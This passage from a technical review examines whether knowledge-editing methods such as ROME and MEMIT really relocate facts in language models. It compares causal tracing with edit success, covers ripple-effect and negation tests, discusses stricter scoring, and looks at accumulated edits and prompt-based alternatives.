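Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best, on average, in the layers where causal tracing had shown the largest effects, and took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. The result fits the memory view, on which an edit should work best where it replaces the old fact. The distributed view could also explain it, since a strong enough change at one point might outweigh what the rest of the network contributes. The two views differ on how the edited model should behave. If the whole network relies on one layer for a fact, changing it there should also change the answers to questions that depend on it. If many parts contribute to the fact, the unedited parts may still contribute information that contradicts the edit.

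### Tracing and editing the same facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact instead of on average. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, an edit to layer 6 should do worse on these facts than on facts that tracing places at layer 6.

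For each fact and layer, they calculated how much of the lost probability tracing recovered, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

Here P is the probability of the correct answer in each run. They then edited the layer with ROME and measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise:

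edit success = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

If an edit raises the new answer from 2% to 90%, its success is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, meaning that edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also tested how much of the variation in edit success could be explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect.

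| Factor | Variation in ROME's success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

The result is less decisive than these percentages make it look. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, tracing has hardly any variation to explain, and most of the 94.7% presumably comes from failures in the last layer. Tracing single facts is also unreliable. Niu and colleagues found that many individual traces lacked the pattern seen in the average, and such errors would weaken a correlation even if the link were real.

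Hase and colleagues also ran experiments that are harder to explain away, repeating the comparison with MEMIT and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Averaged over all their editing methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in edit success. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results were nearly the same for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when success meant giving the new answer to reworded prompts or leaving neighbouring facts unchanged.

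Inserting a false answer might be the wrong task for finding a link, so they tried four others. For the sentence "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose correct ending is "Spain", an ordinary edit might insert "Sweden". The alternatives were:

- tracing reversal, which makes the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the university's name;
- fact erasure, which makes "Spain" less probable;
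- fact amplification, which makes "Spain" more probable;
- fact forcing, which makes "Spain" more probable even when noise hides the name.

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing. It was also the only task with a noticeable link between tracing effects and edit success. When Hase and colleagues used fine-tuning for it, the tracing effects explained about 3 percentage points of additional variation in edit success, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. Even so, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The lack of a noticeable link for erasure is more surprising, because deleting a fact would seem to require finding it first.

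### How an edit can work in a different layer

Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the vectors carry information about the answer, while an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the model's output. If they are right, their result doesn't discredit causal tracing, but a successful edit doesn't confirm what tracing found either.

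It may also be possible to override a fact at any stage of its computation. ROME's search for a new value doesn't require the old fact to be in the layer it edits. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed because they act on a necessary step in processing the subject's name, wherever the fact itself may be. In an experiment that fits this explanation well, they let LLaMA 3.1 8B finish processing a name, then replaced the name's vectors with another subject's in all the layers above. The model lost the correct answer in 99.5% of cases. The vector at the name therefore largely determines the answer, regardless of which weights supplied it. Overriding a fact with ROME is harder, though, because ROME changes the output of only one layer, and later layers could still add the old answer back.

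A third reply is that models store facts redundantly. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They admit that this is odd, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for about 80% of facts make the idea more plausible. But redundancy can't be the whole explanation. If a model has two usable copies of a fact and an edit rewrites one, the other should still push the model towards the old answer, so the edit must also outweigh that copy. Redundancy would make a fact harder to delete than to insert, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that setting a fact's neurons to zero erased it only about a third of the time.

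The memory view could still be right. A feed-forward layer high in the network could store where the university is, and an edit at layer 6 could still override it. But because editing works at almost every depth, it can't show which depth held the original fact. At most, it supports a claim about token position, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as the average traces suggested. Hase and colleagues point out, though, that nobody had checked this for individual facts either.

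### Questions that depend on the new fact

Niu and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. Asked which city he studied in, the model should then answer "Boston" instead of "Dublin", although Harvard is strictly in neighbouring Cambridge. Yao and colleagues call this portability, and tested it with questions that need one further fact, as in this example, questions that use another name for the subject, and questions that reverse the relation. The table gives their results for GPT-J. The last method, IKE, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use such facts.

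| Method | Another name | Reversed | One further fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 73.0% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| MEND | 42.5% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| ROME | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 27.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |
| IKE (fact in the prompt) | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

Success on reworded prompts can mean little. Fine-tuning had a generality of 97.5% with GPT-J on CounterFact, but its changes almost never carried over to questions that needed a further fact. ROME and MEMIT did far better on such questions, scoring 51% and 53%, but this is still well below the roughly 90% that ROME scored on reworded prompts.

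Some of this shortfall comes from the model's difficulty with two-step questions. GPT-J answered only 55.4% of them correctly even when the prompt stated the new fact, and ROME came within five points of that score. In GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the gap was eight points. The other two columns show a clearer weakness of the edits. ROME's key comes from a single name, so another name may not retrieve the new value, whereas a model with the fact in its prompt handled nearly nine in ten of these cases.

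Editing one fact can affect many others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league changes and the country he lives in probably does too, but his birthplace does not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes ripple effects. Their test, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits, such as giving the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, with questions about facts up to two steps away from each change.

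| Test | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Nicholas |
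| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Yes, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known people and places led to more logical errors. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt scored best, but it also left much room for improvement. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on the two compositional tests, and that scores on a related benchmark fell as questions needed more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalization as the hardest category.

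The way ROME works suggests why some of these questions are difficult. The question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the new value can help only if the model identifies the founder before the edited layer and represents him there much as it represents the name "Prince". The question about the professions of Prince's siblings does include his name, but the model has to retrieve Nicholas early enough for later layers to retrieve his profession.

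Like the symmetry tests, these failures don't distinguish the memory view from the distributed view, because the model may store Humphrey's university and his city as two separate associations, each in a single layer. But a model that gives Harvard as his university and still gives Dublin as his city does not know the new fact in the ordinary sense.

### Scoring without help from the answer

The edits' high scores on direct questions also depend on how researchers test them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). They took the 12,715 questions that a chat version of Llama 2 7B got wrong and inserted each correct answer into a fresh copy of the original model. Six editing methods averaged about 96% success under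 the usual scoring for edits, but only 38.5% under the scoring normally used for question answering.

The usual scoring uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. If it gets the first part of "Horacio Coppola" wrong, it still receives the correct beginning before it predicts the rest. Each matching token earns credit, and scoring stops at the length of the correct answer. If a model predicts each token of a three-token answer correctly 90% of the time when given the correct beginning, and errors are independent, its score is 90%, but without that help it would produce the whole answer only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time.

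Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions to measure how much each shortcut contributed. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and add a separate memory for edits.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring for edits | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
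| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No correct tokens supplied | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| No cut at the correct length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

GRACE's score fell from 99.8% to 41.2% when instructions came before the question, so its edits depended heavily on the exact prompt. ROME's edits held up better, and more than half of their total drop came from the last step, when the output was no longer cut off. One edited model then repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the correct answer, "April 1st", but went on to claim that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

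Whether such an output shows that the edit failed depends on the purpose. A user would find it annoying or misleading, but a model that repeats Röntgen's name has produced the new answer and then failed to stop. ROME's 78.3% may therefore be a fairer measure of whether the model holds the fact than its 55.6%, though it is still well below the near-perfect scores in earlier papers. The 38.5% average combines very different results, including 58.5% for ROME and 1.2% for GRACE. According to Yang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues' test procedure was among those that used the older scoring, so some of the portability scores may also include credit for partly correct answers.

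### Edited facts and the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that edits merely associate a name with a new word. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else. They also tried the reverse, inserting the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is.

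The experiment covered nine methods and two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four collections. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the inserted word after editing with MEMIT. In the second and fourth columns, that word is a wrong answer.

| Collection | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
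| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

AlphaEdit did no better on Multi-CounterFact, with 73.1% in the second column. Liu and colleagues concluded that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four collections. Their results for Wiki-CounterFact contradict this, since no method repeated the inserted word after "is not" in more than 8.2% of cases on this model. They do not explain why that collection is so different.

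Unlike Kassner and Schütze's overlap figures for BERT, these results count only real errors, because the edit sets which answer the model should treat as true. Liu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the new and old answers, as Ettinger had done with pairs of endings. After "is not", the old answer should be more probable, because under the edit her mother tongue is no longer French. With MEMIT, the new answer was still more probable in 91.4% of the Multi-CounterFact cases. This is nearly as bad as BERT's result on Ettinger's simple negated sentences, all of which it got wrong.

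But the study doesn't report how often the unedited models make the same mistake about facts they learned in training, so it lacks a baseline. Yoon and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, without any edits, repeated a correct answer after "not" 71.1% of the time. The equivalent figure for MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact is at most 69.4/98.2, or about 71%. The questions and model versions differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that these models generally handle "not" poorly and that an edited fact may behave much like one learned in training.

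The results for negative edits follow largely from how the methods work. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the word "not" comes after the name, so in a causal model the activations at "Darrieux" are identical with and without it. MEMIT searches for a value at that position that makes the model output "English" at the end of the sentence. Nothing in the search discourages "English" when "not" is missing, although the test checks whether the edited model distinguishes the two cases.

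Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B accepted 76.5% of the Multi-CounterFact statements and 33.5% of those from MQuAKE, although it had produced the new answer for more than 90% of the edits in both. Qwen2.5 7B accepted only 31.2% of the Multi-CounterFact statements. Liu and colleagues see these drops as further evidence of shortcuts. However, they excluded statements that a model had accepted both before and after the edit, so every acceptance they counted is a change from "false" to "true". Llama's 76.5% therefore shows that many edits affected a judgement that didn't require the model to write the inserted word. This doesn't settle how deep the edit goes, because a link between "Darrieux" and "English" might be enough to make the statement look true.

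### After a thousand edits

Most of these experiments undo each edit before making the next, but a model in use would have to keep them all. When Yao and colleagues let edits accumulate, ROME still worked after 10 edits but had deteriorated by 100, and MEND was already failing at 10. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and used their stricter scoring. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on QAEdit.

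| Method | New answers given | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.5% | 100% |

The last column shows that ROME and MEMIT had wrecked the model rather than merely failing to insert the facts. Fine-tuning kept about half of the new answers at the cost of nearly everything else. GRACE did no damage, but it also taught the model almost nothing that survived realistic scoring. (In *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), a comparison of ten methods, GRACE kept more than 90% of its edits on both test sets, while ROME, MEMIT and MEND again ended near zero.)

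The test puts MEMIT at a disadvantage, since it is designed to insert many facts at once. When Yang and colleagues gave it all 1,000 edits in a single batch, it did better than with smaller batches, but no method in these batch experiments reached 30% after 1,000 edits. They also split 100 edits into five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but got worse as later batches overwrote it, and each new batch worked less well than the one before.

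One remedy is to treat facts from earlier edits as old facts that the next edit must preserve. If K₁ holds the keys for the current batch and Kₚ those from earlier batches, MEMIT's update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-neuron layer, MEMIT's first edit moved the output for the key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (½, ½), halfway to its target of (0, 1). Suppose a second edit is meant to make the key (1, 1) produce (1, 1). Without the extra term, the second edit moves the first key's output back to about (0.67, 0.33), undoing a third of the first edit's change. With the term, the output moves back only to (0.6, 0.4).

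AlphaEdit combines this idea with its projection, and Liu and colleagues gave the same protection to the other methods they tested. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit still produced 95.6% of the new answers on Multi-CounterFact, and MEMIT 98.2%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 86.0% and 93.4%. Protecting earlier edits therefore seems to prevent most of the collapse, and the projection did not further help keep the new facts. However, the projection is meant to protect the model's other knowledge, which Liu and colleagues deliberately did not measure. Their scoring is also easier than Yang and colleagues', so these percentages don't show how well the 2,000 facts would survive in ordinary use.

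### Supplying the fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative to editing the weights is to supply new facts in the prompt. A program can keep the facts in a database and search it for those relevant to each question. The database can hold thousands of corrections without one overwriting another, and deleting an entry removes that correction completely.

Supplying facts in the prompt also did best on RippleEdits and, among the methods compared above, on all three of Yao and colleagues' portability tests. *Knowledge Updating?* argues for abandoning weight edits and using prompts instead. It attributes the edits' poor portability to memorizing tokens, and says the belief that a fact has a location in the network is unverified.

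Adding a fact to the prompt can also cause errors. In Yao and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, IKE had a reliability of 99.6% on GPT-J but a locality of only 35.6%, compared with 93.6% for ROME. The added text changed nearly two thirds of the answers that should have stayed the same, much as a misprime changed BERT's answers. Models also sometimes answer from their weights even when the prompt contains a relevant fact.

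A program can limit the harm by first checking whether a stored fact is relevant. SERAC, another method in the same comparison, keeps its edits in a memory and uses a classifier to check whether any of them applies to a question. If one does, a second model answers using the stored edit. Otherwise the original model answers. SERAC's reliability on CounterFact was 99.8% and its locality 98.9%, but it answered only 5.5% of the questions that needed one further fact and 17.8% of those that used another name for the subject. Retrieval therefore also has a portability problem, because a stored fact isn't used when the program fails to match it to a question that depends on it.

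Weight edits need no search and no extra text, and they work for anyone who has a copy of the model. Researchers have also tried using them to remove private information or reduce bias, where a note in the prompt would be a poor substitute. For these uses, it matters whether an edit replaces the old fact or only outweighs it. If an edit only outweighs someone's address, the model may still output the address when the question is worded in a way the edit doesn't cover.
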